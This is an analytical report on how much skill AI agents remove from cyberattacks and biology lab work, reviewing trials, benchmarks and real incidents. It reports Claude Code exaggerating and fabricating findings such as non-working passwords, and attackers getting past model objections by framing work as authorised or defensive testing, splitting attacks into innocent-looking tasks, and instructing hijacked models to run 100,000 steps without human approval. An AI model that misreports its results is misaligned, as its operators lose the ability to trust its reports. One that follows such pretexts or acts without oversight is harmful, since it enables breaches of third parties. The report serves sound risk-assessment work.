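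Even so, results with the assistant depended heavily on the user. People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for people with little experience. Among people who knew little about hacking contests, 64% of those with AI experience reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those who also knew little about AI solved one challenge or none. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so the measure probably also reflects some hacking skill.

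Refusals also mostly affected people with little AI experience, whose logs contained 91% of the errors caused by the models' safeguards. One of these people had asked outright for someone's social security number. The agents didn't have this problem, perhaps because they wrote their own instructions for each step.

With the same models on the same challenges, agents beat most human teams, though one human team beat every agent. The comparison is imperfect because the scoreboard included contestants who were not in the study, the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the chat assistant had some tools of its own. Still, it suggests that much of the problem in RAND's trial could have come from the chat format, even with 2025 models.

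The agents themselves differed enormously. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each one solved.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best model in the weakest scaffold solved no more challenges than the weakest model in the best scaffold. The two more successful agents could install tools as needed and type commands directly. The NYU and Cybench agents, which researchers had built for this kind of contest, had fixed or custom tools that sometimes didn't fit the challenge.

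Even a person who can only choose a product therefore makes an important choice. With Sonnet 4.5, picking Claude Code instead of the Cybench agent would have meant eight more solved challenges. Choosing a product takes much less skill than hacking, and a person who follows someone else's recommendation could need none.

Expert help still made a difference among the highest scores. The commercial agent's developers had it retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with occasional guidance. It solved two of them, which raised its score by 800 points to 5,700, enough to have won the contest. The developers already knew where the agent had failed, so the gain may overstate what an expert would add during a first attempt.

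Results from another contest suggest that skill can matter even when people have agents. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. However, Hack The Box was analyzing its own event, and the two groups may have differed in more than their tools.

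### A robot dog, with and without people

An experiment that didn't involve misuse compared people using an older model, the same model alone, and a newer model alone. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The organisers randomly assigned four to a team with Claude Opus 4.1 and four to a team without it.

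The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On four programming tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. The true difference may be larger, because the organisers gave the team without Claude a hint when it couldn't connect to its robot. On the other hand, all eight participants used Claude every day at work, so taking it away may have disrupted them more than it would disrupt most people. With only two teams, one unusually good or bad programmer could also have changed the result.

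When the organisers tested Opus 4.1 alone beforehand, it got stuck connecting to the robot and couldn't do the tasks, so the people clearly helped.

Less than a year later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code. It finished the four shared tasks in an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the agent's commands and told it when to go on to the next task. The researcher's role was roughly that of the approver on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy.

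Plugging in the laptop may have given the agent a head start, since the human teams had spent a lot of time choosing among several ways to connect. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the agent also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, and much of the agent's code worked the first time.

Improvement in the model clearly mattered on the robotics tasks, where a 2025 model working alone failed. In the hacking contest, by contrast, 2025 models did well as soon as they had a suitable scaffold. Better models and better scaffolds could plausibly both have contributed to the jump between RAND's two studies, but it is impossible to tell from the published comparisons how much each contributed.

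Ilie and colleagues see a three-stage pattern in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work themselves. They say they have seen the same pattern in cybersecurity. Anthropic had already predicted in the first phase's report that help to people often comes before autonomy. The robot tasks fit the pattern, although measurements at two dates can't show much of a middle stage. The commercial hacking agent that solved two more challenges with occasional guidance is a better example of people helping a model.

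On one task, Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball and in position to knock it home, but it controlled the robot too poorly to bring the ball back. The non-experts with Claude had failed at the same point in 2025. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it with more time and a better scaffold. Until they can, success at that step depends a great deal on who is helping.

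### Working exploits by morning

Researchers or developers started the agents in RAND's re-test, the agent-only part of the hacking study, and the second phase of *Project Fetch*. One report, however, describes non-specialists doing so with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially released only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on another machine. By morning they had a complete, working exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw.

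Carlini and colleagues report this anecdote without saying how many engineers tried, how often they succeeded, what software they chose or what they typed. An engineer at an AI company is also an unusual novice, who can presumably read code, knows how to run an agent and can ask a colleague who specializes in security for help.

But the rest of the report makes the story believable. In the company's own searches for flaws, the prompt was a single paragraph that essentially asked the agent to find a vulnerability, and the model found almost all of the flaws without further human help. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment.

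Outsiders could check only a little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed and Anthropic was withholding the details. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports further improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. These results are independent support for the model's general ability, but much weaker support for the claim about untrained staff, which would need a test with untrained people.

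A search like this can also be expensive. Anthropic ran its agent about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Someone without security training might therefore need a large budget or a lot of luck.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero at developing exploits on its own. Yet it was one of the two models with which Claude Code completed all of RAND's practice attacks. Whether a novice can rely on an agent therefore depends on the task. Someone who gave Opus 4.6 only a goal could have completed the practice attacks but almost never produced a working exploit for Firefox. Success on the Firefox task might still have depended on the user knowing how to write exploits.

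## Has the user's part shrunk in real cyberattacks?

People who attack real companies with AI now do much less of the work themselves than they did in mid-2025. It is harder to establish whether they also need less skill, because investigators often find an attacker's servers and instructions without identifying the attacker. The operators they know something about range from a government-backed espionage group to a man who also used his hacking agent to improve his CV.

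### A state group and an amateur

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of an attack run mostly by AI. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. A handful of the attacks succeeded.

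Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses and sorting through stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. That makes the operator an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale. In a case Anthropic had found only three months earlier, people directed the intrusions throughout.

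GTG-1002 also did skilled work that the estimate may not capture. It built a framework around Claude that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and it got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company. Someone also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

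A person's share of the work also doesn't show how much they contributed to its success. Ten minutes of human work could save an operation if the person catches a false result, but might add nothing if they approve whatever the agent proposes. Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the speed and number of requests, which can't show whose decisions mattered. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers doubted the figure almost immediately.

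A lone hacker's attacks are a better test of what an unskilled person could do than those of a well-resourced state group. Malware researchers at OALABS obtained one such hacker's complete working folder. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, it held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. His prompts were vague and full of typos. He pasted in lists of addresses, and the agents looked for known flaws, wrote programs to exploit them, stole the data and wrote a report on each victim. Claude objected nine times and Codex once, but he got past the objections by claiming the work was an authorised test.

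He breached at least 14 companies, apparently without earning anything. One of the machines held a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but he couldn't open the encrypted file that contained its keys. This case is probably the strongest evidence that someone with little skill can succeed against real targets, because the researchers could read what he typed. However, he worked from a server he had already broken into, so he may have had some skill beforehand, unless an agent had helped him with that too.

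In another case, an agent handled the break-in better than the extortion. An attacker, whom the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, used the agent to hold a company's database to ransom. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that a person set up the infrastructure, found the first login and chose the victim. The agent did the rest, at one point going from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. But it encrypted the data with a random key, so the victim could not have recovered anything by paying. The bitcoin address in the ransom note also seems to be one often used as an example in online tutorials. An experienced extortionist who read the note before it went out might well have noticed the address.

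### Short instructions and many targets

By the autumn of 2026, some operators seem to have supplied little more than a goal and money. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found that criminals had left about two dozen installations of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents, open to the internet. Through one, he watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents break into the websites of more than 100 companies, according to Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

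The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. From 25 September, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the AI cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per breach. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out that this is not a confirmed bill. It is also uncertain which models the agents used.

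About 100 breaches in 1,200 attempts is a success rate of roughly 8%, at about $4 per attempt. That rate would be poor for an attacker who had to get into one particular company, but it hardly matters to one who will take any online shop. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance, 28 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one breach, for less than $120. An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit can therefore make up for a lack of skill by making many cheap attempts.

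It is also unclear what the hacker gained, because Reuters could not determine how much data left the companies' systems. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack had reached a separate site with only product-support information, and the engine maker Cummins was looking into a report about a site run by an outside vendor. Still, some of the agents' work impressed Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience. When they found no weakness in one big company's main application, they searched for related systems, found an exposed control panel and spent hours working out a way in. He had assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision.

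Another campaign suggests that attacks with a low price per target can still take a lot of preparation. The security company Gambit found that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into at least 30 websites in five days in September for about $8,000, or around $270 per site. The Bulgarian site Таралеж relays these figures from Forbes in *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни* and adds that the hacker had been building the infrastructure since July. The servers held data on at least 618,000 credit cards, though nobody has established whether the hacker used them.

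In mid-November 2026, Google reported a system that went further. Its threat researchers said they had, for the first time, seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws with no person in the loop. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes their evidence, which came from an exposed server that ran a program called exploit_agent. The program compared web software before and after a security fix, looked for the flaw the fix had repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it. Someone had labelled the AI access in Russian as being for a "pilot".

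So the user apparently did nothing during an attack. It is less clear how well the attacks worked. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, the server held data stolen from victims, but Google didn't establish that exploit_agent's own exploits had obtained it. Google also didn't name the operator or say how many victims there were. The server also held scripts for use after a break-in, which a person may have run. The system attacked flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, so it could work only on websites whose owners had not installed the update.

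Six months earlier, Google had described criminals who used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors probably interfered with its use. Exploit_agent removes the need for a person to do that last step, although a program can make errors too. After two security fixes in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and Help Net Security reports that defenders had to check each one.

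### Who used ARTEX?

On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that takes AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. It has no model of its own and connects to models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), the FBI said ARTEX lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Some attackers gained privileged access to a system less than three hours after first targeting it.

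The FBI's statement is about what the tool makes possible, but many of the tool's known users had plenty of expertise. Microsoft attributed one campaign to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group. CrowdStrike, a security company, attributed another to a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda.

In a third case, South Korean police have arrested seven people over attacks on some 90 organisations. The alleged ringleader had no degree in information technology and seems to have taught himself from blogs and videos. But he had worked in penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The group began its attacks in September 2025, ten months before ARTEX came out, so it could already carry out attacks without ARTEX.

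This case allows a rough comparison of the same people before and after the ringleader reportedly began using generative AI heavily in August 2026. Police suspect that AI played a part in 60 of the attacks, according to Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. If most of those 60 came after the start of August, the group went from about three victims a month to more than twenty, while police were already catching its members. That would be a large gain for someone who could already carry out attacks. But the group demanded about $272,000 from 38 organisations and received only $226, from one of them.

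The person who attacked several South Korean banks that autumn may fit the FBI's description better. Researchers who read the attacker's files think, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell Korean data, which an established data thief would probably have known. But the attacker also ran two main servers and nine proxies, and gave Claude Code written directions for testing systems, so they may have been a competent hacker who was new to selling stolen data.

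### When somebody else pays for the AI

Attackers who steal access to a model may not even need money. AI companies bill customers through an account key, and anyone who steals the key can run up charges on the owner's account. Attackers can also use models that some organisations run on servers left open to the internet. Using a stolen key or an open server without permission is called LLMjacking.

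In the summer of 2026, an attack program sent its full instructions to a decoy that Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The program's operators expected a real model to carry them out. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that the instructions told the model to look for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The hijacked model's owner would pay for the computing, and the operators would stay anonymous and not risk a ban on their own accounts.

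Symantec concluded that an agent like this lowers the skill an operator needs. That is plausible, but the decoy didn't carry out any of the instructions, so they show what the operators intended but not whether it worked. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec also didn't say how many operators there were or how many victims they compromised.

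Amazon found signs of a similar scheme operating. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoys captured records from ARTEX agents in October and early November 2026, in which stolen keys were used to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. Such a scheme could continue without further spending by its operator. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon could not verify the results the agents claimed on other people's systems. This is a serious gap, given GTG-1002's trouble with invented findings.

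Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, saw victims run up fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. At about $4 a site, the cost in the campaign Fagerland watched, $100,000 would pay for some 24,000 attempts. People who can't steal access can buy it from underground shops, where Help Net Security reports prices from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill). Biometric Update's *Agentic ransomware attacks show LLM ‘narrating its own intent the entire way’* reports that, according to Sysdig, an attacker who runs an agent on stolen access pays "close to zero".

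Stolen access lets an attacker without money make as many attempts as one with money, though it doesn't make the agent any better at attacking a given target. For an attacker who will accept any victim, the number of attempts may matter more than the success rate.

### Has the skill moved to the tool builder?

When a beginner succeeds with ARTEX, much of the skill may have come from the person who wrote it. The news site The Record identified that person as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, who denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. In another case, ITPro, citing Google's research, reports that an attacker gave an AI agent a simple prompt and a playbook of prepared instructions, and compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. Whoever wrote those instructions may have supplied most of the expertise.

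The cases differ in how much anyone knows about the operator and in who built the framework.

| Case | Operator's skill | Evidence about skill | Who built the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | High | Built its own framework and ran several intrusions at once | The operators |
| OALABS hacker | Low | His prompts and his mistakes | Anthropic and OpenAI, as general programming agents |
| Breach of 100 companies | Unclear | A short instruction that set out preferred tactics | Cairn's author |
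| exploit_agent | Unclear | None, unless the operator also built the system | Unknown |
| South Korean group | Fairly high | The ringleader's earlier job | ARTEX's author, for the later attacks |
| South Korean banks | Unclear | Chat histories and server files | ARTEX's author and Anthropic |

A short instruction is especially hard to interpret. Someone might write fewer than 100 characters because they are a beginner with nothing to add or an expert who knows exactly what the agent needs. The hacker in the Reuters case briefly outlined preferred ways of breaking in, which suggests at least some knowledge.

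*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on skill, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Technical skill was part of this score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared).

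Using an agent didn't distinguish the riskiest accounts either, since 80% of all the accounts used Claude Code. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to GTG-1002's scaffold, which let Claude connect the stages of an attack and act on what it found. They expect scaffolds to become the main difference between dangerous users and the rest.

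However, the score measures how concerning an account's activity was and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The sample may also hide some of the effect of skill. If Anthropic notices skilled users more readily, and unskilled ones mostly when the AI has helped them a great deal, the unskilled users in the sample will look more dangerous than unskilled users usually are. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

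The user's own skill may matter less than before, even if that skill has moved to the tool builder. An expert has to write a framework only once, and copying it takes almost no effort. ARTEX's developer removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. For someone who downloads a copy, assisted success depends largely on the model and the framework. This includes people who want to do harm but could never have written such a program. The builder's skill is a good reason not to attribute the whole effect to the model's weights, but it is weak evidence that users still need expertise.

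Not every case needs a specialised attack framework. The hacker in the OALABS case used ordinary programming agents, as did RAND's researchers when they re-ran their hacking challenges with simple prompts. Guru and colleagues also warn that people with little skill may become able to build expert-level frameworks themselves. If so, a user might not need to find an expert's tool.

### Who gets caught, and who reports it

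Much of this evidence exists because attackers were careless. Fagerland and Google's researchers found servers that their owners had left open, and the OALABS hacker worked from a server that belonged to an acquaintance of the researchers. Google says open-source attack frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI likewise found that ARTEX produces noisy traffic, although it works so fast that defenders have little time to respond. Published cases therefore probably include too many clumsy operators and too few skilled people who run agents quietly. They also leave out beginners who tried an agent, failed and gave up.

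Many of the organisations that publish these accounts sell security products or AI models and may benefit from alarm, which is a reason to check their figures. But they don't always choose the frightening interpretation. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Mandiant said in March 2026 that it did not see 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Anthropic also published Claude's false results alongside its own claims about autonomy.

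Press reports can make attacks sound more successful than they were. Some accounts of ARTEX say that one campaign gave attackers access to Microsoft accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. IBTimes UK explains that this is the number of organisations where the attackers tried to sign in, and iAfrica reports that the security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised. For Vapor Panda, iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organisations out of more than 200 targets, while The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached targets, which would imply a far more capable agent.

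Anthropic made a much stronger claim in its September 2026 threat report, which, according to CyberScoop (2026), concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that once separated state-backed hackers from lone criminals. The cases give this some support for poorly defended systems. In *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (The Korea Times, 2026), experts said the attackers had targeted supporting networks with weaker security rather than the banks' core systems. The FBI also considers ARTEX particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. GTG-1002 got into some high-value targets, but it had skilled operators and failed against most of the organisations it targeted. None of these cases clearly shows a beginner with an agent getting into a well-defended system.

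## Can an agent replace the user's skill in a biology laboratory?

Agents can now do a good deal of the computer work in biology, but a person or a robot still has to do the laboratory work. A hacking agent can read and change its target directly, whereas a biology project also involves buying materials and working with living cells. An agent could therefore make the user's skill unimportant for the computer work while it remains decisive in the laboratory.

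### Computer work

Biologists use specialised software to predict the shapes of proteins, compare DNA sequences and design new molecules. Many of these tools are hard to use because the user has to know which one suits the problem, put the data into the right format and work out why the program has crashed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, points out that AI can lower this barrier without advancing biology, by helping people use existing tools.

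*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) tested agents built on seven leading models. The agents first had to choose a tool. Given a list of 53 and a particular function, such as designing a protein, six of the seven models chose correctly more than 80% of the time. All seven did worse when the question described a whole design problem and left the agent to work out which function it needed, although those questions may simply have been harder.

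The researchers then gave the agents the code of two tools and a basic job to do with each. With one tool, the agents had to repeat a calculation from a published paper whose tables of results had been removed. With the other, they had to redesign a protein. Most agents could do these jobs, but few did them correctly every time. Failures often came from a single mistake, such as mishandling a data file. Lee and colleagues think a diligent person who checked the agent's work could have prevented many of these failures, even without knowing the tool. Such a person would improve the results through patience rather than knowledge of biology.

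The study also tested, in a limited way, whether the user's knowledge mattered. The researchers wrote several versions of each request, with increasing biological detail, to imitate users who knew more. The extra detail generally helped with one task, redesigning a well-studied fluorescent protein. It didn't help consistently with the others, and many models did worse on one of them. Lee and colleagues think this happened because the added facts had little to do with the agents' mistakes.

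An imitated expert therefore had no dependable advantage over an imitated beginner. But a real expert can do more than write a longer first message. The agents worked alone after receiving the request, so nobody could spot an implausible half-finished result and tell the agent to redo it. The researchers also didn't run the laboratory tests needed to check whether the redesigned proteins would work.

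*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with biologists who had doctorates or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. The experts had up to five hours for each task and couldn't use AI. One task was to design pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, and another was to write a program for a laboratory robot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.33 on the design task and 0.20 on the robot task. Every model tested beat the median expert on both. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the design task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on the robot task.

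These results probably exaggerate how far agents have overtaken biologists. Only 12 experts did the design task and nine did the robot task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* explains that the experts fell behind most consistently in coding, and that their motivation probably varied. A biologist who worked with a good programmer might have done much better.

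Refusals also complicate the comparison. Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the attempts at the design task, and its perfect score excludes them. If every refusal counts as a failure, its agent-alone success was below 50%. Counting them all as failures may not be quite right either, because a response can begin with a refusal and still help. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, some responses of this kind included part of a solution.

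*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black), published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2026, describes a non-biologist's attempt at a harder kind of computer work with an agent. The developers of a freely available AI model trained on genetic data had left some data out of its training for safety. Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology, tested whether Claude Code could help her undo that precaution. She partly succeeded in one weekend, for about $760. An expert had earlier needed several weeks to do something similar.

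The comparison overstates the agent's skill, because other researchers had since published code that made the job easier. The improvement was also not statistically significant on data that the model had not seen in training. Righetti and colleagues think this result poses little danger, since better models were already public.

The agent seems to have replaced the user's biology skills more completely than her engineering skills. Lukosiute had to rent suitable computers and adjust some technical settings. After a restart, the agent didn't repeat an earlier correction to the data, and she didn't notice. Someone with no background in either field might have got stuck much sooner, but the experiment didn't include such a person.

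### Can AI teach what people learn by practice?

Much of a biologist's tacit knowledge resembles that of an experienced baker, who can feel when dough needs more kneading but may struggle to explain how. Biologists know how to move between containers without contaminating them, and can often see under a microscope that cells are unhealthy before they can say what is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much this protects against misuse. The Los Alamos researchers who ran the ten-person pilot described earlier think the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Brent and McKelvey reject the assumption that making a biological weapon requires hands-on knowledge that can't be put into words. In support of their view, a model can answer follow-up questions, unlike a printed protocol, and much of the knowledge that seems unwritten may be recorded somewhere, such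 as in a forum post or a manual's troubleshooting page.

Some test designers have tried to capture tacit knowledge in questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with photographs. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than any expert who took the test. But whoever wrote each question had already noticed the problem and chosen the details that mattered. A novice in the laboratory has to notice the problem, then describe it well enough for the model to help.

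*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, in which novices did laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with no safety filters to block dangerous questions.

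The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, and completing all three was the trial's main measure of success.

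Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of the rate without it, or raising it to more than 2.5 times that rate.

The researchers had planned for many more participants to succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the results and saw one another's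 forecasts.

People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish, which could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

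Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may pick up tacit knowledge better by watching someone demonstrate a technique than by exchanging messages. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

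The results don't fit neatly with the idea that AI can supply facts but not hands-on skill. Growing cells takes clean technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it, and it was the task on which AI seemed to help most. On the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Much of this work is done on a computer, so a newer agent might remove some of the difficulty, since agents in Liu and colleagues' study did well at a related design task. But producing the virus was also much harder than the researchers had expected, and better design software would not necessarily have helped with that.

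The trial also offers some evidence on whether AI's benefit depends on the user, though only for growing cells. Prior experience with biology or AI didn't detectably change how much AI helped. Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had higher odds of success, by a factor of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but the two are so close that AI doesn't appear to have made reasoning ability matter less. Because every participant was a novice, the trial can't show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and trained biologists.

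The participants used AI through ordinary chat products, and Hong and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to more elaborate systems or automated laboratories. In other ways the trial was easier than a real project, because participants had an equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything, and didn't have to combine the separate tasks.

Before these results came out, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, were funding a wet-laboratory study, in which people handle physical materials. The study would test whether a leading AI model helps novices complete a multi-step procedure, compared with novices who have only the internet. This appears to be the trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They list both organisations among their funders, their design matches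 the announcement, and they had the kind of expert advisory board it describes.

### What went wrong between the person and the model

The Los Alamos pilot was small enough for the researchers to watch each person closely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. On the second attempt, the gap narrowed to one person.

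Completing the steps didn't guarantee the intended product. A final chemical test confirmed the product for only three people with ChatGPT and two without. One other person in each group had apparently done everything required and still failed. Counting only confirmed successes lowers both success rates by 20 percentage points, so uplift stays at 20 points. A novice working alone without access to such a test might not know that the work had failed.

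Before the pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that used a camera and voice, expecting untrained people to prefer it. Its instructions frequently included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. People also found the voice and camera distracting and generally went back to reading text. The version used in the pilot seemed to avoid these problems, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

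If an agent wrote and ran its own software, the user would not have to read long answers or relay error messages. In a laboratory, though, the agent would still depend on a novice for physical tasks such as finding the right switch, unless a machine did them.

### Why one hard step can preserve the user's advantage

A project that needs both design and bench work fails if either part does. In this invented example, a novice has a 20% chance of getting the design right and a 10% chance of doing the bench work correctly. A trained technician's chances are 80% and 60%. An agent gets the design right 95% of the time regardless of who uses it, and a robot does the bench work correctly 50% of the time. If the two parts succeed or fail independently, the project's chance of success is the product of their chances.

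| Who does the work | Novice's project | Technician's project |
|---|---|---|
| User does both parts | 2% | 48% |
| Agent designs, user works at the bench | 9.5% | 57% |
| Agent designs, robot works at the bench | 47.5% | 47.5% |

When the agent does the design, the technician is 6 times as likely as the novice to succeed, down from 24 times. But the gap between their success rates grows slightly, from 46 percentage points to 47.5. The user's design skill no longer matters, but the novice still fails nine times in ten because of the bench work. Even a perfect design agent could raise the novice's chance of success only to 10%.

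The gap between the novice and the technician closes when the robot does the lab work. But the technician would get better results by hand, so real users' results would still differ if they could choose whether to use the robot. For a novice with no bench skill, access to automation could matter more than any further improvement in the agent's designs.

### Robots at the bench

In June 2025, Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini-high in a real laboratory to write programs for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers. The robot was to carry out a routine DNA assembly with a commercial kit. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot and the locations of the materials, and passed back any error messages. Once a program ran without errors, the assistant made no further changes to it. The assembly worked in all three attempts.

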